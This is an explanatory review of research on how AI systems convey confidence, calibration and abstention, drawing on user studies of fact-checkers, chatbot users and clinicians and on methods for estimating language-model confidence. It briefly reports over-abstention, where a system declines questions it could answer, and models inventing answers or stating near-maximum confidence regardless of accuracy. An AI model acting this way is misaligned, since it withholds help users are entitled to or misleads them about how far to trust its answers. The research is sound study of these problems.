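# What users want from an AI that explains its decisions: calibrated confidence and admitting when no conclusion can be drawn

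## What confidence, calibration and abstention mean

Many people who use AI systems to check claims, get advice and make decisions want more than an answer. An explanation is what a system tells a user about why it reached an output. It can include evidence and reasons, as well as how sure the system is, what makes it unsure, and whether the evidence supports any conclusion. Most of the systems discussed here are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to write replies. These programs can produce false statements as fluently as true ones (researchers call plausible but false statements hallucinations), so readers cannot judge from the prose alone how far to believe them.

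An invented case shows how the main terms fit together. Two years ago, a town lowered the speed limit on its residential streets. A resident asks an assistant whether the new limit cut road injuries by a third, as the mayor claims. The assistant finds a council report that shows a drop of a third, but only for the first year. Two sources cover both years, but police records show a drop of 35% and hospital records a drop of 10%. The assistant could reply in at least four ways.

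- "Yes, the new limit cut road injuries by a third."
- "Yes, the new limit cut road injuries by a third. I am 70% sure."
- "Probably yes, but the council's report stops after one year, and the police and hospital figures for the full period disagree."
- "The evidence does not settle this. The council's report stops after one year, and the police and hospital figures for the full period disagree. A count that matches the two sets of records case by case would help."

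The flat verdict comes with no explanation. The percentage signals doubt without explaining it. The "probably yes" reply gives reasons but no number, and the last reply uses the same reasons to justify giving no verdict on the mayor's claim.

### Explanations as answers to questions

Expert systems already produced explanations in the 1980s, but much of the later work on explainable AI relied on researchers' own intuition about what a good explanation is. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started from what users might ask and treated an explanation as an answer to a question. They wrote a bank of such questions and showed it to 20 designers who worked on AI products at IBM. The questions fell into nine types, four of which were about the system as a whole: what data it learned from, what its output means, how well it performs and how it works. The other five were about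 single predictions, such as why the system made a particular prediction, why it did not make another, and what would have to change to get a different result.

The question bank had no separate type for doubt about a single answer. Such doubt came up under performance, which the designers repeatedly ranked at the bottom. They dismissed confidence scores shown on their own because users could not tell what to do with them. One designer remarked that "nobody goes around saying how confident they are", since people trust speakers to tell them when they are unsure. These are designers' reports about users, all from one company, so they are fairly weak evidence of what users want. The bank had more lasting use as a method. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) used it to build a design process in which users' questions guide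 the choice of explanation technique and the evaluation of the result.

An explanation can describe the evidence correctly but be wrong about how the system reached its decision. In the example, the police and hospital figures do disagree, but that may not be why the assistant said "probably". In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) call an explanation introspective if it comes from the process that produced the decision, and a post-hoc rationalisation if something else generates it afterwards to fit the decision. They warn that users may be unable to tell which kind they have been given. The resident can tolerate this, because anyone can look up the hospital figures, but it is a worse problem for an engineer who needs to find out why the assistant went wrong.

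### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being correct. Stated confidence is what the system shows the user, which may be a number, a label or a phrase, such as "70% sure" or "probably". The two can differ, since a model can write "70%" even when its internal workings would support a different probability.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A single answer cannot reveal much about this. If the assistant puts 70% on the mayor's claim and the claim turns out to be false, nobody has caught the assistant in an error, because about 30 in every 100 of its 70% answers ought to be wrong. If 50 in every 100 are wrong, the assistant is overconfident: its confidence is higher than its accuracy warrants. (There are several formulas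 for measuring the gap.)

An assistant can be perfectly calibrated overall without helping users judge whether a particular answer rests on enough evidence. Suppose it judges many claims like the mayor's, half of them with only a partial report and half with complete records. It is right 50% of the time with the partial report and 90% with complete records. If it says "70%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is the same in both situations. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, therefore also require that when the evidence changes, confidence should change by as much as the chance of a correct answer does. They give the example of a patient who has been tired for two months and looks iron deficient. A careful doctor orders more blood tests before settling on that diagnosis, and the tests may reveal coeliac disease.

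Li and colleagues also point out that whether evidence is enough depends partly on the reader. A model that already has a lot of information about the subject may answer correctly from a fragment that would be too little for another model, so they measure sufficiency by how often a given model answers correctly from given evidence. This definition is sensible for deciding whether a model should answer now or keep searching. A user who has to check the answer may want more evidence, because a correct answer from the model's memory still leaves the mayor's claim without a source.

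### Two doubts behind one percentage

"70% sure" could describe doubt about the claim or doubt about the evidence for it. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of how experts convey what they do not know, calls the first direct uncertainty and the second indirect. Its example is a coin that someone flips and covers before looking. The direct uncertainty is easy to express as a probability of one half for heads. But if the coin came from a trickster, it might have two heads, so confidence in the one half depends on what is known about the coin's origin, which is hard to reduce to a number. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty is a direct uncertainty, while doubts about the forensic expert's competence are indirect.

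One part of the second doubt, the amount of evidence, can be treated exactly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a coin of unknown bias. An observer who starts with no view about the bias and then sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next time with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives one half after one head in two tosses, and also after twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the estimate rises to 3/5, or 60%, in the first case but only to 22/43, about 51%, in the second. Identical confidences can therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence, which matters to anyone deciding whether it is worth looking for one more report.

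Language models do not reliably keep track of how much evidence they have. Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, followed by new tosses, and used the shift in each model's estimate to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was worth. The correct figure is 64, but it was between 20 and 53 when the models read the tosses one by one, and between 9 and 151 when they read a summary of the counts. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. When the models first wrote down the counts in a reasoning step, the figure returned to between 58 and 67. Documents of mixed quality are presumably harder to weigh than coin tosses. Evidence can also be plentiful but inadequate. The police could have recorded thousands of collisions and still have missed every cyclist who went straight to hospital.

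"Insufficient evidence" is the verdict that the available evidence neither proves nor disproves a claim. A system can hold this verdict with high or low confidence, and the verdict can be wrong. The assistant might be 55% confident that the mayor's claim is true and 95% confident that these three documents cannot settle it. These figures are consistent because they apply to different statements. A user who sees only the 55% may think the assistant has reached no conclusion, although it is confident that the evidence is insufficient.

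Human fact-checkers treat this kind of result as worth reporting. One fact-checker interviewed about automated tools for *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) said that "the lack of information is also information", since it can show readers that a popular belief has no good data behind it. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real claims for testing automated fact-checking, has separate labels for claims with "not enough evidence" and claims with conflicting evidence. Its instructions tell annotators to use the "not enough evidence" label even when a fact-checking site called a claim refuted only because nobody had found support for it. The mayor's claim has both problems, because one source is missing information and two others contradict each other.

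The usual confidence score does a poor job of separating doubt about an answer from doubt about whether the question can be answered. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five models and sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly, and those that had no proper answer. The score, based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its own reply, separated correct answers from the rest fairly well but hardly distinguished wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. Even a classifier trained on such scores detected unanswerable questions only slightly to moderately better than chance (0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With real questions from Reddit users that rested on a false assumption, the result fell to between 0.50 and 0.58. The models were small by current standards, and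 a question with a false premise is not quite the same as a claim with thin evidence. Still, a low score can mean either that the answer is probably wrong or that the question has no right answer, and those call for different replies.

### Abstention and policy refusal

Abstention means giving no answer because the system lacks the knowledge or the evidence. A policy refusal means declining a request because of its content or the harm that could follow. The same words, such as "I can't help with that", can express either, and research papers use "refusal" for both.

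The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention broadly as any refusal to answer, with three possible grounds in the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates these grounds with matched questions. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous until the user adds "2006". A question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie* has no answer because the novel does not exist, while the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy. A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock raises a problem of values, unlike a request for one on planning the week's meals.

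The lock-picking request differs from the others because the model may know how to pick a lock. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes safety refusal, where the model declines even though it could comply, from epistemic abstention, where it has no sufficient basis for a reliable answer. This narrower use of "abstention" is better for understanding what users need, because more evidence or a clearer question can end an abstention but not a policy refusal. A resident who mistakes an abstention for a refusal may give up on a question that a better document would have answered.

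The line between a hedged answer and abstention is harder to draw. The grading instructions in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about videos, count a hedged reply as an answer if it commits to something, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left". Those in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. The assistant's "probably yes, but" is an answer under the first rule but could well be an abstention under the second. Wen and colleagues would allow for partial abstention in between. Abstention rates are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different rules.

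The last reply to the resident is an explained abstention because it states why there is no answer and what would help to get one. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how much models know and how often they make things up, recommends a similar "constructive abstention", in which the reply guides users to reliable information. The test also shows that abstention can prevent hallucinations. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct descriptions in 38.8% of cases, but Llama abstained more and hallucinated in 30% of cases, against almost 59% for Gemma.

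The opposite failure is over-abstention, when a system declines to answer questions it could have answered correctly. If the town's records were complete and matched, and the assistant still said nothing was settled, the resident would lose a good answer for no benefit. The rule for when to abstain has to balance this loss against the harm from wrong answers.

### Wanting, rating and deciding

Overreliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. If later records show that injuries fell by only 10%, a resident who believed the flat verdict relied on it too much. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to 52% of the questions that had no answer, and users accepted the invented answers more than half the time. Preventing overreliance is one of the main arguments for showing doubt, but users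 may not welcome the doubt. Researchers can study what users want from an explanation by asking them, having them rate replies, or measuring how well they decide, and these methods may give different results.

The reasons people give can be a poor guide to their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalisation when explaining which emails they wanted help with, but neither factor predicted which emails they preferred help with. One explanation the paper offers is that people give reasons that sound professional because few like to admit that they want to avoid effort. Similarly, people who tell an interviewer that an AI should always admit its limits may be giving the answer that sounds respectable, even if they are sincere.

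Ratings have a different weakness, because users may prefer a false answer to none. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people correct answers, hallucinations and, in most conditions, replies in which the system said it was unable to answer. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers, but they preferred hallucinations to no answer, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers. So users could easily rate the flat verdict about the speed limit above the honest reply that the evidence supports no conclusion. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, had already warned researchers against judging explanations by users' impressions.

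The remaining measure is the quality of the decision, which explanations have often failed to improve. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) got 37.0% of a hard task right by themselves and 49.8% once they saw the AI's answer. After also reading its explanation, they were more confident but got 48.8% right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model similarly led people to follow the AI more without improving their decisions on average. With only the prediction, they had been fairly good at following the AI more often when it was right.

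More reliance is not always worse, however. In the first of these experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. If that figure held for the task, people who accepted every answer would have done far better than the participants did.

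## What people say they want from an AI's explanation

Researchers have mostly used interviews and surveys to study what people want from an AI's explanation. The fullest evidence comes from fact-checkers, everyday chatbot users and hospital staff, and all three groups ask for sources and reasons. They agree less about how the AI should express doubt. Many want to know how sure the system is, but some find a confidence score useless without a reason, and a few busy clinicians would rather hear less.

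### Fact-checkers

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviews took place by video in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers asked participants to talk through a claim they had recently checked, which tied the answers to real work.

These professionals most want to be able to repeat a check. All ten said that a published fact-check should link to its sources, data and tools so that readers can reconstruct it. One Polish fact-checker tells readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to look at. Another avoids paid AI detection tools because her readers could not run them.

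They expect similar openness from an AI system, which should show which sources it looked at, how it searched them and why it chose the evidence it used. An American journalist said she would still open every source to make sure "it says what the AI says it says". The group also preferred primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original footage, whereas automated fact-checking systems have tended to rely on news articles and Wikipedia. For the mayor's claim about road injuries, they would want the police and hospital records themselves.

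They found technical accounts of the software of little use. The same journalist once followed a tool's link to an explanation and found a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which she could not understand. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a person's posts from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

An explanation in these terms may not match what the software did. Three interviewees would accept that if the explanation was easy to follow and to pass on to readers. Others feared that an explanation too far from the actual process would be unreliable, and the American journalist worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". A log of searches and opened pages could satisfy both groups because journalists can read it and it records real steps, but it would not show how the system weighed what it found.

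#### "70% sure because"

Fact-checkers already see stated confidence in tools that detect AI-generated images and audio, which often give a percentage with their verdict. Several did not know how the tools calculated these percentages or how to interpret them. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said it would be "amazing" if a tool reported that it was "only 70% sure because" the report it relied on came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted, but that a percentage alone would make him more sceptical.

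His example concerns the quality of the evidence, which a percentage does not show. He can also act on that information by looking up the scientist or finding another report. The designers at IBM had made much the same complaint about confidence scores shown on their own.

Some people found the numbers useful. An Indian fact-checker who was about half sure that an item was AI-generated said that a tool's high confidence score made him more confident too. Relying on the score this way is reasonable if the tool is well calibrated, but he couldn't easily check whether it was. He and several others ran the same file through more than one tool and compared the results.

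Eight of the ten interviewees talked about explaining uncertainty, partly because the researchers noticed early on that people reacted to confidence scores and began asking about them. Interviewees had raised the topic first, though, and some had described using several tools to settle conflicting scores. It is therefore fair to treat the wish for explanations of uncertainty as real, but we can't infer much from these interviews about how common it is among fact-checkers in general.

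#### Missing evidence and "unverifiable" claims

When fact-checkers cannot find the information they need, they contact someone who may have it. A Ukrainian journalist, for example, described asking environmental experts whether a figure was realistic. Warren and colleagues conclude from accounts like this that an automated system should recognise when it lacks the evidence for a verdict and explain what is missing, so that the fact-checker can get it. This requirement is more convincing because it is based on how people work as well as on what they say they want. In the speed-limit case, a reporter who learns that nobody has matched the police and hospital records knows whom to call.

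Seven interviewees also wanted to know who had built a tool or what data it was trained on. A Nigerian journalist had found that most tools did not work with African accents. He could not have learned from a general warning about accuracy that the tools would have trouble with his own recordings.

The group disagreed over what to do with a claim that nobody can settle. Three had abandoned such claims for lack of information. Others thought an "unverifiable" verdict was useful information and worth publishing, and one of them sets out all the evidence and lets readers decide. The disagreement may be partly practical, since the three described being forced to give up and did not argue against publishing. An AI system that reports insufficient evidence would help both groups. A newsroom that drops these claims saves time if it learns this early, and one that publishes them needs the full list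 of what the system found.

Warren and colleagues recruited volunteers through mailing lists, social media and a conference, and interviewed them only in English. They heard no new themes after the eighth interview, which is somewhat reassuring given the small sample. However, the tools were from 2024, so some complaints about accuracy are probably more outdated than the wish to see sources.

### Everyday chatbot users

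In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied people who use chatbots for ordinary questions. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 in March 2025 and surveyed 1,000 adult users in the United States that May.

The interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about the side effects of a medicine. The chatbot showed high confidence in one reply and low confidence in the next, using a label, a percentage, a label with a drop-down, or wording such as "reliable sources agree". Everyone thought it would help to know how confident a chatbot was. One said he would then know "how much research I should put in myself".

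Most participants preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact. The same young man was content with a label for a simple question but wanted a percentage for anything about his health, and he would want that percentage to be 100%, which an honest system could rarely give. A few others found percentages vague because nothing showed how the chatbot had arrived at them.

The interviewees disagreed about what the percentages measured, so the numbers were less exact than they looked. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the reply was correct, while others took it to be the share of the reply that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several people switched between these meanings within a single interview.

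These readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who sees "85%" as a probability will expect some such replies to be wrong, while someone who sees it as the accurate share of the reply may look for the one bad sentence in an otherwise sound answer. The woman who thinks the chatbot has done the checking will not look for errors.

The interviewees also wanted sources, but disagreed about how many. Some were satisfied with one credible source, while one person asked for three from different places and another suggested at least ten. They liked to see the relevant passage quoted next to the claim because opening links takes effort, and one admitted she would probably not bother if she was in a rush. One interviewee had followed chatbot links to websites that were fake or did not exist.

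All eight young people supported showing confidence, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had shown them confidence displays, with a medical question as the example, and asked what they thought. The confusion about what the percentages meant is stronger evidence, because nothing in the set-up encouraged it.

#### What the survey found

The survey drew on the polling company YouGov's online panel, with quotas to match American adults by age, gender, race and education. It included only people who used a chatbot at least once a month. For each of ten topics, respondents rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its response. Health ranked highest, at 79%, followed by legal matters (77%) and financial planning (72%). The figure was 59% for everyday needs such as recipes and trips, 58% for relationship and family advice, and 42% for role-play, entertainment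 or games.

It is easy to say yes to this question because the imagined warning involves no extra reading, slower replies or unanswered questions. The 42% for role-play and games suggests that some people would call almost any extra information important, since a chatbot playing a character has little to be right or wrong about. The order of the topics is more trustworthy than the percentages, because a general habit of agreeing would raise every topic by a similar amount and could not easily produce the 37-point gap between health and role-play.

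The same people said they most often checked what chatbots told them by looking for more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, or reading what others had said about the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence level and comparing several chatbots were among the least common checks.

This may not be a contradiction, since a person can sensibly want the warning and never ask for a confidence figure. The warning appears by itself, whereas users have to think of requesting the figure and then believe it, even though it comes from the system whose answer is in doubt. Still, the finding counts against the idea that a confidence figure is what users miss most. They seem to put more faith in evidence from outside the chatbot.

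When asked whether chatbots gave enough information to judge how far to trust a response, 59% of respondents answered "somewhat" or less. About four in five had noticed a false or inaccurate response in the past 30 days, and 95% felt at least somewhat confident that they could judge accuracy themselves. These last two figures may be misleading because people can report only the errors they notice, so someone who misses most errors will report few and feel like a good judge of accuracy.

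The survey shows that users care about reliability, and care more when the stakes are high. It cannot show that a confidence display would help them. In an experiment by the same team, such displays changed first impressions only slightly.

### Hospital staff

Hospital staff have to act on an AI's output, often quickly, and they are accountable for the result. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 people at one hospital try a prototype for planning shifts. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan the shifts, and four were nurses, who work them. The prototype forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. In some versions a shaded band around the forecast showed the range of likely values, and a wider band meant more uncertainty.

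One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another said that an experienced planner gained little from hearing that the program was unsure, but that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for spare staff. The information was useful when it helped with a decision, and Rollwagen and colleagues recommend that displays of uncertainty suggest a response when uncertainty is high.

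Nine of the 16 wanted explanations with the forecasts. One wondered why the system had picked out a particular date, and another why it could predict absences precisely on some days but not on others. This is similar to the fact-checker's "70% sure because", though their jobs are very different.

The design of the display explains part of the frustration. When the researchers asked which days had the highest uncertainty, many participants chose the day where the band peaked instead of the day where it was widest. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, participants averaged at least 0.94 when picking days that needed action but only between 0.28 and 0.50 when picking the most or least uncertain days. A written note on how to read the band did not solve the problem. Of 44 comments on the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five positive, but many of the commenters had misread the chart.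 The counts are also rough because the researchers had trouble agreeing on how to classify the comments.

Participants rated their certainty in their decisions at 3.9 out of 7 when they saw the band, compared with 5.0 without it. Rollwagen and colleagues treat this lower certainty as a drawback, but it could also be the right reaction to an uncertain forecast. We can't tell which from the study, because how sure people felt had no clear relation to how well they did.

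The prototype also suggested changes to a shift plan, and in one version it gave a short reason for each, such as less overstaffing. People liked the reasons, making 32 positive comments about explanations and only four negative ones. But they accepted hardly more suggestions with the reasons (an average of 4.5 out of six) than without them (4.4). Eye-tracking glasses showed that they spent 65% of their viewing time on the plan itself when they had the reasons, compared with 73% when they didn't. The reasons may therefore have replaced some checking.

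#### When the AI should hand a case over

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians with the right to prescribe, most of them from a single university hospital system, about an AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. It described a safeguard that stops the AI and sends the case to a clinician when the AI's confidence falls below a set level. Asked how much this safeguard affected their willingness to allow AI prescribing, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without the safeguard.

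Support for letting an AI prescribe without a clinician's sign-off was at most about 5% for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. The two thirds who would not permit AI prescribing without the safeguard would therefore not necessarily accept it with the safeguard, since a clinician who rejects the whole idea would give the same answer. In another question, respondents rated the safety of two systems that the form labelled "Calibrated" and "Uncalibrated", which made the expected answer fairly obvious.

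Two questions were about what the clinician should see when the AI hands over a case. In the first scenario, the AI was unsure because the evidence did not clearly favour any of several defensible drugs. 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options with the AI's relative confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's clinical data, with no recommendation. In the second scenario, the AI was unsure because its training data contained few patients like this one. Support for the summary fell to 36.9%, and 46.9% wanted the data alone.

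The cause of the doubt changed what many clinicians wanted to see, and a single confidence score would not have shown them that cause. This result is stronger than the one about the safeguard because the same people answered both questions and neither had an obvious "right" answer. The clinicians were still divided over unfamiliar patients, and some wrote that they wanted both displays. The form also had no option in which the AI lists what further information would help, although the fact-checkers' way of working calls for one.

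Some doctors complain that current systems never admit doubt. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Belgium interviewed 11 physicians and 16 patients in late 2025. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," said one radiologist. Physicians pointed out that the AI gives an answer even when they would stay unsure or consider several possibilities. They trusted AI least in diagnostic grey zones, where they also thought it could be most valuable.

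#### How much explanation clinicians need

Surveys can make the demand for explanations look almost universal. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, a survey of about 440 doctors with intensive care experience, 87% agreed that the results of AI must always be comprehensible to the treating physician. Few doctors would want to reject that principle, and "comprehensible" could mean a clearly worded result or an insight into the algorithm. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 64% of cardiologists reported high trust in AI for treatment decisions, and 84% did for AI that gave a rationale. The survey cannot show whether the extra trust would go to correct recommendations.

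Interview findings are more mixed. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, which covers patients with several long-term conditions, nine of 20 professionals said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if it came with its rationale, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. They also thought the rationale would help them discuss the decision with the patient. More of the professionals (16) insisted that the tool be simple to use and work smoothly with existing patient records.

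The clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as its accuracy was high. Some pointed out that their own judgement also relied on instinct they could not fully explain. In emergencies they had no time to reason about a computer's output, and one said, "I actually want to know less".

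A guarantee that a system is accurate would remove the main reason for inspecting its reasoning, but no real system comes with that guarantee for the next patient. The argument about time is stronger. An explanation that a doctor could use in a clinic may be a nuisance in an emergency department, so a short warning with details on request would probably suit both settings better than a full explanation every time.

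### Who wants to hear about doubt

How much explanation people want depends heavily on the stakes and difficulty of the decision. Six clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* linked the need for an explanation to how complex the patient's condition or the choice was. One nurse said an alert about moving a patient to another bed needs little explanation, unlike a diagnosis of pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease. Similarly, most fact-checkers did not care how a tool picked out claims worth checking, where a mistake does little harm, but they wanted much more explanation from a tool that judged whether a claim was true. The chatbot survey's ranking of topics also fits this pattern. This is one of the better-supported findings because it holds across different jobs and research methods.

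Experience may matter too, though there is less evidence for this. A senior nurse in the same study said that junior staff who are still learning need explanations more than senior staff do. One participant in the scheduling study thought the uncertainty display would be most useful at the start, and another said something similar about the reasons for suggested changes. These are mostly opinions about what colleagues need. A beginner may learn from an explanation but is also less able to notice when it is wrong.

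In interviews by Koshmanova and colleagues, some patients wanted more information so they could take part in decisions, while others preferred to leave complex matters to their doctor. In the same project's survey of 51 men with prostate cancer, 71% agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% would want such tools in their own care and another 45% were unsure. The 28 who were unsure or unwilling rated nine possible worries. About half were highly concerned about losing human contact and about who would be accountable, and they more often rated an inaccurate diagnosis as a moderate concern. For some patients, then, a better explanation on a screen would not address their concerns, because they want a doctor to explain the result and take responsibility for it. The respondents were 67 on average, trusted their health care institutions and had only read about the tool, so younger or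 less trusting patients might answer differently.

Unexplained doubt can also cause worry. In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a trial with patients around the time of surgery, members of the public who advised the researchers warned that the word "uncertainty" may provoke anxiety if nobody explains it. They found the message more reassuring when it also said that professionals were responsible and would oversee the AI. Patients who were told openly that AI information can be general or uncertain, and were told who interprets it, were less uncertain about AI afterwards than patients who received only supportive conversation. The trial cannot separate the effects of the explanation and the reassurance because patients received them together, but it does suggest that staff need not hide doubt to keep patients calm.

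#### Numbers, reasons and responsibility

Most young chatbot users liked percentages and several fact-checkers found them unhelpful, but the two groups were comparing different things. The chatbot users mostly preferred a number to a label such as "high confidence", while the fact-checkers preferred a number with a reason to a number alone. Several chatbot users also wanted to know what a confidence score was based on. A short statement with a number, its meaning and the main cause of doubt would meet most of these requests. The planners who struggled with shaded bands might also accept it if it were brief and included advice on what to do.

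The groups differ more in what they have to do with the explanation. A fact-checker has to show it to readers, so every step must be public and repeatable. Someone who asks a chatbot about a recipe only has to satisfy themselves. A prescriber may have to defend the decision after a patient has come to harm, and whether the AI warned of doubt could matter to that defence.

LaRocco and colleagues asked respondents to assign responsibility for a harmful prescription on a scale from 0 to 5. In two of the cases, the AI had passed its decision to a clinician, who agreed with it. Respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high confidence, by 0.16 points on average. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they know about the AI's doubt before making a judgement.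 It could equally mean that warning clinicians shifts some of the blame onto them. One respondent wrote that they would never want to use AI if the clinician could be held responsible at all. Clinicians may therefore want to know about an AI's doubt for the patient's sake, but have reason to fear being blamed more if they are told.

Neither the chatbot survey nor the prescriber survey included a question about what people would give up for more caution. An AI that hands over every doubtful case will hand over many it would have got right, and each one takes up a clinician's time. LaRocco and colleagues asked who should set the confidence level that triggers a handover, but not how high it should be. Only 5.3% of respondents chose the AI company, and 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or a mixed body that includes patients.

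## How a model's confidence is estimated and checked

An AI needs a measure of doubt before it can hand its doubtful cases to a clinician. Language models do not attach a probability of being right to each answer, so developers have to estimate one. They can read the probabilities the model gives to its own words, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or train a classifier on its internal workings. These methods can give quite different figures for the same answer, so it matters which one produced the "70%" a user sees.

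### Token probabilities

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, these probabilities give a confidence in each answer with almost no extra computation. Suppose the assistant must write A if the mayor's claim about road injuries is true and B if it is false. If A has a probability of 0.56 and B has 0.24, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the confidence in A is 0.56 divided by the combined probability of A and B, 0.80, which is 70%.

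Confidence is harder to estimate for open questions because one answer can be worded in many ways. "Injuries fell by a third" and "there was a 33% drop" mean the same thing, but the model splits the probability between them. A common shortcut is to average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. But many tokens are easy to predict from grammar alone, so the average partly measures fluency.

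The method requires almost no extra computation per answer, but it needs the token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question perhaps ten times and see how often the answers agree. Models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the answers can differ. If the fall in injuries is a third in six answers, 10% in three and zero in one, the confidence in "a third" is 60%. This method needs only the answers, so it works with any model.

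A second model groups the replies by meaning, for example by checking whether two replies imply each other, because comparing the exact words would miss that "a third" and "33%" match. Semantic entropy, a widely used measure of how scattered the replies are across these groups, is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of replies in each group. It is 0 if all ten replies agree, 2.30 if they all differ, and 0.90 for the six-three-one split. A six-four split gives 0.67, even though the leading answer still has 60% of the replies, because the replies are divided between two answers instead of three.

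Generating ten replies takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and grouping them adds more. The total is larger for reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated confidence at up to 20 steps in each chain and generated ten alternative continuations for each step, or as many as 200 for a single answer.

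Agreement also misses errors that the model makes every time. If its training text repeated the mayor's figure often enough, all ten replies might contain that figure, and the estimated confidence would be 100% even if the figure was wrong.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to estimate the confidence of a model behind a commercial service is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way, asking for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 on every question. The instructions defined 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

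A model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates its answer, and the number can follow patterns that have little to do with the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a network) that gave nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models tended to give multiples of five. Some also gave their chosen answer less than 25% on questions with four options, which makes little sense because the most likely of four options should have at least a 25% chance of being right.

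### Classifiers on internal activations

While a model processes text, it computes thousands of intermediate values, called activations. Researchers can record these for a large set of answers already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier to predict the mark from the activations. Running the classifier on new answers takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The method requires marked examples and access to the inside of the model, so in practice it can be used only by the company that runs the model or by people using a model with public weights.

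These classifiers can pick up information that is missing from the model's stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the activations that carried well-calibrated information about accuracy. A separate direction controlled the stated confidence. The two were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction), so changing one hardly affects the other. The researchers greatly reduced the calibration error by adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence followed the accuracy signal.

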